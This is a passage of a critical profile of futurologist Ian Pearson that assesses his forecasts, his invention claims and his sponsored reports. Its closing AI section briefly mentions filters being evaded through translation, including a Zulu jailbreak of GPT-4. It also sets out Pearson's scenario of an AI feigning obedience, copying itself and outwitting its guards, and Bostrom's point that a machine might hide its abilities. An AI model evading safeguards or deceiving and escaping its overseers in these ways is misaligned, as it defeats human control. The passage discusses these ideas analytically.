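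Some of Hughes's details need correcting. He says IBM's ASCI White was the first machine to pass ten trillion operations a second, but its 12.3 trillion was a theoretical peak, and it reached about 7 trillion on the standard benchmark. Japan's Earth Simulator passed ten trillion in measured speed in 2002, still two years ahead of the forecast. Hughes is a little hard on the forecast that ATM switches, which carry voice and data in small fixed-size cells, would be in widespread use by 1998. Telephone companies installed many of them in the late 1990s, though internet technology later replaced them. He describes three-dimensional video calls, which Pearson forecast for 2023, as still experimental. Google and HP announced a commercial system in 2025, at about $25,000 before software, so the forecast was perhaps two years early for a commercial product and much more than that for an everyday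 one.

Hughes is too generous with the broader forecasts. He lists "everyone in advanced nations will be computer literate" among those that have come to pass. In its survey of adult skills in the 2010s, the OECD found that about a quarter of adults had little or no experience with computers or lacked confidence in using them. Pearson had also changed his mind, since the 2005 timeline puts even 95% computer literacy in an advanced nation no earlier than the 2030s. Hughes also lists "Virtual companies to be dominant", although most large companies still have offices and staff. The forecast that electronic shopping would become normal for many products holds up much better. Hughes's list and the table above are both selections, so they can't give an accuracy rate for all 200.

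### Text messaging

Pearson's directory entry at the World Academy of Art and Science lists text messaging and the active contact lens among his inventions. These claims are easier to judge if we ask separately whether he had each idea, published it, patented it or built it.

Accounts of what Pearson did about texting vary. Infobip says that in October 1991 he had the idea of texting with the keypads of landline phones, and that his employer did not believe it would take off. Matthew Hughes writes in KnowTechie that Pearson published a document that year on how to send texts through landlines, but does not give its title. Maxim's *Meet the Man Who Sees Networked Brains, Virtual Immortality, and Endless Orgasms* says only that he "predicted the rise of text messaging" in 1991. None of these accounts cites a patent or says that he built anything.

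By 1991 other engineers had been working on mobile texting for about seven years. SMS, the short message service that made texting popular, was part of GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones. *The “WHO CREATED SMS” debate*, a history of the standard, traces it to a document from joint French and German trials in October 1984, which called for a service to send written messages to mobile users and confirm their arrival. The history names Friedhelm Hillebrand and Bernard Ghillebaert as its fathers. The BBC's *Texting SMS pioneer Matti Makkonen 20 years on* traces the idea to a telecoms conference the same year, where Makkonen, a Finnish official, suggested mobile messaging over a pizza. Makkonen disliked being called the father of SMS because so many others had worked on it. Hughes's date of 1982 is probably too early, because European telephone administrations set up the GSM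 group only that year.

BT engineer Kevin Holley helped turn the idea of text messaging into a working service. In his lecture *The Birth of Text Messaging*, Holley (2026) dates the inclusion of written messages in the GSM work to February 1985. The length of a message was still unsettled in 1991. SMS had to share the networks' signalling channels, where a packet could hold at most 272 bytes. The signalling header took 96 bytes and the SMS header another 36, leaving 140 bytes, or 1,120 bits, for text. At seven bits a character, that was enough for 160 characters. Late in 1991, new header features threatened to cut the limit to 116 characters, and Holley got the problem fixed.

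While Pearson was proposing texts from landline phones, a colleague at the same company was working out how many letters would fit in a text from a mobile. BT's laboratories had also tried a system for dialling up to send a message to a pager and dialling back to confirm delivery, but the transmitter was bigger than the pager and customers weren't interested. Neil Papworth, an engineer at Sema Group, sent the first SMS, "Merry Christmas", over Vodafone's network on 3 December 1992 (Papworth, 2012).

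Pearson may well have thought of landline texting independently, and the idea was reasonable, since BT later offered it. But he did not invent text messaging as most readers understand the term. A writer could say that, by his own account, he proposed in 1991 that texts be sent between landline phones.

### The active contact lens

Pearson has a better claim to an early idea with the active contact lens, though not to an invention. Maxim reported in 2016 that he had foreseen it more than 20 years before, which would mean by about 1996. The article compares it with the lens Google was then developing, but Google's was meant to measure glucose in tears and had no display. The 2005 timeline lists the active contact lens for 2011–2015, so Pearson had published the forecast by 2005. However, the entry is only three words long and includes no design, and the accounts that credit him with the invention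 don't cite a patent or a technical paper. Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer, filed a patent application for a contact lens display in 1999.

Pearson did not always describe the lens as his own. In *Augmented Reality in a Contact Lens* (2009), he said it was possible that "scientists will have created" one within a few years. The same article mentions a prototype that researchers at the University of Washington had already made. He also told the *Daily Mail* that people would put a television lens in their eye in the morning and take it out at night. Live Science's *Contact Lenses to Double as TVs* linked this prediction to a report that the electrical retailer Comet had commissioned.

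Other people built the lenses. Scientific American's *Computerized Contact Lenses Could Enable In-Eye Augmented Reality* describes a team's attempt to fit light-emitting diodes, circuits and antennas into modified contact lenses. An international group then made what Physics World's *Digital contact lenses come into focus* called the first working prototype. It appeared in 2011, at the start of the period Neild and Pearson had forecast, but its display had a single pixel. The forecast therefore came true only as a laboratory demonstration, not as a lens on which a person could watch television.

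Progress since then has been slow. The American company Mojo Vision built a lens with a tiny high-resolution display, which its chief executive wore briefly in 2022, but stopped developing it in January 2023 for lack of money. Lenses with sensors have done better, and doctors can already use one to track changes linked to pressure inside the eye. The University of Waterloo's *Contact lenses that deliver far more than vision correction* still lists a head-up display as a possible future use of contact lenses. As of December 2026, no company appears to sell a lens with a display.

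## What has he done since leaving BT?

Pearson left BT in 2007 after 22 years, 16 of them as its futurologist. He later told an interviewer that he had outgrown the office, had taken on a lot of outside work, and had interests that no longer always matched BT's. Eventually, he said, both sides decided that he should go. This is only Pearson's account, and it doesn't make clear whether he resigned or negotiated his exit. He said he had never looked back, and doubted that anyone would want to employ him full time again.

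For some years after Pearson left, Nicola Millard was BT's "customer experience futurologist". She studied how customers and call-centre staff use technology, a much narrower subject than his.

### Futurizon

Pearson's biographies mention no gap between his leaving BT and founding Futurizon. TravelMole's *e-Wire Q&A with futurologist Ian Pearson* (2008), published that April, describes him as setting up the company "this year" (and spells it "Futurison"), so it may date from early 2008. The World Academy of Art and Science calls it "a small futures institute" and Speakers Den "a startup futures institute". "Institute" overstates its size, since the talks and reports described below are all Pearson's own work, and Futurizon seems to be mainly his trading name.

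He sells talks, seminars, consulting and written forecasts. He has said he works with different clients every day, sometimes several in a day, and never has to do corporate administration. Few of them are on record. Emerj's *Episode #96*, a podcast interview, names Canon and the games company EA among those that have commissioned forecasts from him, but doesn't describe the work. Speakers Corner, another agency, publishes a note of thanks from the market research firm GfK and lists him in its £3,000–£5,000 fee band. Lecturers who charge by the talk need regular bookings, and newspaper coverage helps a great deal in getting them.

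He could also say what he liked. In the TravelMole interview he complained that airports trusted fingerprint readers too much, and blamed "idiot environmentalists" for biofuels that pushed up the price of food. He thought aeroplanes running on lithium polymer batteries were "just around the corner". Eighteen years later, small electric training aircraft exist but no electric airliner does. He also expected that within a few years tourists at the Tower of London would put on a video visor and watch Henry VIII marry Anne Boleyn. (The wedding was probably at Whitehall. The Tower is where Henry had her beheaded.)

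### Forecasts for sponsors

Much of Pearson's later work reached the public through companies that paid him to write about the future of their own industries. For example, he spent six months on a study called *Future of Sleep* for Travelodge, the British budget hotel chain. The press release announcing the results (Travelodge, 2011) included an illustration of a future hotel room called the "Sleepstimulator", a biography crediting him with inventing text messaging, and phone numbers for two people at Grayling, a public relations firm.

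Pearson predicted that by 2030 hotel guests would choose a dream from a menu, as they would a film, and share it with their family. They would learn languages while asleep and watch television on contact lenses with their eyes closed. Couples in different places would link their nervous systems through electronics on the skin. The last two forecasts rely on ideas he claims as his own, the active contact lens and "active skin".

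Nobody can yet choose a dream in advance, but Pearson's more modest forecasts have done better. He expected that monitoring people's sleep would make it possible to diagnose some medical conditions, and in 2024 the American regulator cleared watch software that looks for signs of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Alarms that wake people at a suitable point in their sleep cycle were already on sale in 2011.

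The dates were also rather inconsistent. Travelodge's release switches between 2025, 2030 and 2035, and The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, noted that a report with 2030 in its title consistently discussed 2035. One caption has mobile phones extinct by 2035, a forecast he later revised more than once.

The New Atlantis also asked why anyone would still travel if virtual reality was going to be so good, which is the best criticism of the study. Pearson expected guests to tour local attractions, go to the theatre and hold business meetings without leaving their hotel rooms, but people with that technology could do the same from home. A forecaster working for Travelodge's investors would have had to consider whether hotels would lose customers, but Pearson gave Travelodge the cheerful story about hotels that it was paying for.

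The press mostly repeated the story. The Irish Examiner's *Virtual love making could be in hotels by 2030* began by reporting that a hotel chain "has discovered" this possibility, which made a forecast sound like a research finding.

Hewden, which hired out building machinery, commissioned a similar report in 2015, tied to 21 October, the date to which the characters travel in *Back to the Future Part II*. According to The Construction Index's *What would construction look like if Marty McFly went forward another 30* (2015), Pearson predicted that by 2045 builders would wear powered exoskeletons and that carbon-based materials would allow buildings up to 30 kilometres high, with spaceports on top. That is about 36 times the height of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. He told Hewden's readers that he got things wrong about 15% of the time, and that he hoped to have retired before anyone could prove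 him wrong. In 2010 he had claimed similar accuracy only for forecasts ten years ahead, while the Hewden predictions looked thirty years ahead.

### The robots of 2025

Pearson's most widely repeated forecast since leaving BT comes from a 2015 report on the future of sex. Guarino confirms in *Futurologist*, an article for the news site Inverse, that Bondara, a British sex toy retailer, commissioned it. IBTimes UK gave the report's main dates as 2030 for virtual sex becoming as casual as looking at pornography, 2035 for many people owning toys that work with virtual reality, and 2050 for sex with robots overtaking sex between humans. The report also predicted that a few wealthy enthusiasts might start having sex with robots "as early as 2025".

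Larson, in *Of course we’ll all be having sex with robots by 2050*, objected that the paper included no methodology and served partly to advertise Bondara's new products. Pearson seems to have reached one of his figures by simply extending the current trend. He expected the British sex toy market, then growing by 6% a year, to grow sevenfold by 2050, to £1 billion. At that rate, a market becomes nearly eight times as large in 35 years. He also relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to argue that robots would have very capable AI by 2050, but neither trend shows how many people would prefer a robot to a person.

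Newspapers then brought the forecast forward by 25 years. *The Sun*, a British tabloid, ran the headline "Women Will Be Having More Sex With Robots Than Men by 2025". The following summer, Rediff's *Women to sleep with robots?* (2016), which took the story from the *Mirror*, opened by saying that everyone would be making love to robots in less than ten years, but later gave the date as 2050.

The *Sun* headline became a long-running joke online, and as 2025 approached a reporter phoned Pearson about it. In Know Your Meme's *Futurologist Who Predicted We'd Be 'Having Sex With Robots By 2025'* (2024), he complained that the tabloids had changed his meaning, saying he had written only that the practice would start in 2025 and might catch up with human sex by 2050. He was right, as his quotes in IBTimes UK show, and he had also told Guarino that the market would still be small in 2025.

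He stood by both dates but had made the first easier to meet. In 2015 he told Guarino that the robots available then fell far short of "a proper sex robot" and mainly lacked emotional intelligence. By the end of 2024, he expected people to start with ordinary household robots, built to fetch and carry, and fit attachments to them. Almost any robot could fulfil that forecast, and it would be very hard to show that nobody had tried.

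### Books, inventions and broadcasts

Pearson has written eight books, according to recent biographies. An agency listing includes two, both from his BT years: *The Atlas of the Future* (1998) and *Business 2010: Mapping the New Commercial Landscape* (2005), which he wrote with Michael Lyons. In 1999 Thames & Hudson published a third, *Where's IT Going?*, which he wrote with his BT colleague Chris Winter. His books since leaving BT include *You Tomorrow*, *Total Sustainability* and a science fiction novel, *Space Anchor*. He appears to have published these later books himself.

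The number of books stays at eight in the biographies below, while his other totals keep rising.

| Biography | Years as a futurologist | Inventions | Television and radio appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers Den | not given | more than 1,750 | over 675 |
| Quartz | 26 | more than 1,800 | well over 750 |
| Live Forever Club, earlier profile | 29 | 1,850+ | over 850 |
| Live Forever Club, later profile | 30 | 1,900+ | over 850 |

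If Pearson counts his career from 1991, Quartz's biography dates from about 2017 and the later profile at Live Forever Club, a website about extending human life, from about 2021. The totals are presumably his own, and none of the biographies itemizes them. The figure for broadcasts is believable because it works out at fewer than thirty a year, which is not many for someone who takes most calls from local radio stations.

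Pearson's figure of more than 1,900 inventions by 2021 evidently counts ideas, not inventions in the sense most readers will assume. To reach it, he would have needed almost one invention a week from the day he graduated. Thomas Edison, who had a laboratory full of assistants, held 1,093 American patents. One of Pearson's ideas is the "inverse rail gun", which would use a short electromagnetic launcher to accelerate a long tape. He presented it online with what he called a crude illustration. Another is active skin, which he conceived in 2001 as electronics printed on the skin and connected to the nervous system. The total is still large, but "more than 1,900 ideas for inventions" would describe it fairly.

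### What he has said about AI

Pearson became much more cautious about AI after he left BT. In 2005 he had wanted conscious machines partly for safety, but in *Benign AI* (Pearson, 2015), a post for the Lifeboat Foundation's blog, he wrote that "Building a conscious AI is dangerous" and that building a superhuman one was extremely dangerous. Several well-known scientists had recently warned that AI might threaten humanity, and Pearson welcomed them to the discussion. He recalled coming across plans for drones with AI in the missile industry in the early 1980s, and debating the ethics of machine consciousness at BT from the early 1990s.

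His argument depends on whether a machine is conscious. He thought a machine without consciousness has no free will, so its owners can keep it within limits. His example was Watson, the IBM system that had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The danger with such a machine is that people will misuse it. Its makers can add filters that block certain words or subjects, but a user can get round them with another language or a private code. The machine also can't tell whether someone asking about computer security wants to protect a system or break into one.

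This part of the post has held up very well. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by translating forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu.

Pearson expected a conscious machine to pose a different sort of problem, because it might develop wishes of its own, notice its restrictions and look for abilities its owners didn't know it had. It might then appear to obey while making an unrestricted copy of itself somewhere else. If it could also design better versions of itself, its descendants would soon be able to outwit the people guarding them. He compared dealing with such a machine to bringing up children, who may turn out well if treated well but decide for themselves in the end. He thought an advanced AI might need rights, property and a budget of its own, and might turn against humanity if people treated it as a slave.

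The weak point in Pearson's argument is that it ties danger to consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence*, published the year before, that a very capable machine could cause disaster simply by pursuing a badly specified goal. Such a machine might hide its abilities if that helped it reach the goal, whether or not it was conscious. If Bostrom is right, Pearson worried too little about machines that aren't conscious, even if he was right about conscious ones.

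His remedy was to connect human brains directly to computers first, so that people would have access to at least as much intelligence as the machines and a good chance in any fight. He expected a full link in 2040–2045 or later, about twenty years after the 2020s date given in the 2005 timeline. He therefore concluded that it would be best not to build a superhuman AI until after 2050. This was advice, unlike his predictions at BT of when such machines would arrive.

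He doesn't explain in the post how to make every company and government wait. He also argued in the Emerj interview that creating an AI smarter than humans may be much easier than enhancing the human brain, which would make the plan harder still because the dangerous technology would probably arrive before the protection. The link itself might also be dangerous. In a passage of the Bondara report that Larson quotes, Pearson wrote that electric currents can temporarily switch off a brain, and that people would need protection from hackers.

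Pearson spoke on a panel that CNBC hosted at the World Government Summit in Dubai on 13 February 2018, according to Futurism's *A Renowned Futurist Says We Should Merge With AI to Protect Humanity*. He said that AI "could be billions of times smarter than humans at this point". Taken literally, this was false in 2018, and he was most likely talking about some later point. He said that, like Elon Musk, he did not think it safe to develop superhuman computers before a direct link to the brain existed. Musk had already founded Neuralink to develop such a link.

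Four months later, Pearson set out his theory of machine consciousness in a series of slides. He wrote that he had lectured on the subject hundreds of times but had never produced a clear explanation. He now believed that the neural networks of the day could not become conscious, however intelligent they were. He had in mind networks in which signals pass only from input to output. Brains also have feedback loops, which he thought act as a short-term memory and give the brain time to sense its own sensing. This develops his remark in 2005 that consciousness is "just another sense". He also thought, following the roboticist Hans Moravec, that a conscious machine's hardware probably had to be analogue, using continuously varying signals instead of digits.

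He predicted that if researchers turned to feedback, "we could have conscious machines in no time". But engineers had been building networks with feedback loops since the 1980s, and by 2018 such networks were in everyday use for speech recognition and translation. So feedback alone can't be enough, and his case depends mostly on the analogue hardware, which he argues for less fully. He acknowledged that he might be "talking nonsense". He had once expected a conscious computer to be possible before 2020, but in 2018 he thought most of the field was working on the wrong kind of machine.

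Know Your Meme published an interview with Pearson about sex robots on 31 December 2024. He suggested that someone could build a robot combining chatbots such as ChatGPT, artificial voices, and programs that generate images and video. In the published interview, he didn't say whether these new AI systems had changed his mind on superhuman AI or the wait until 2050.
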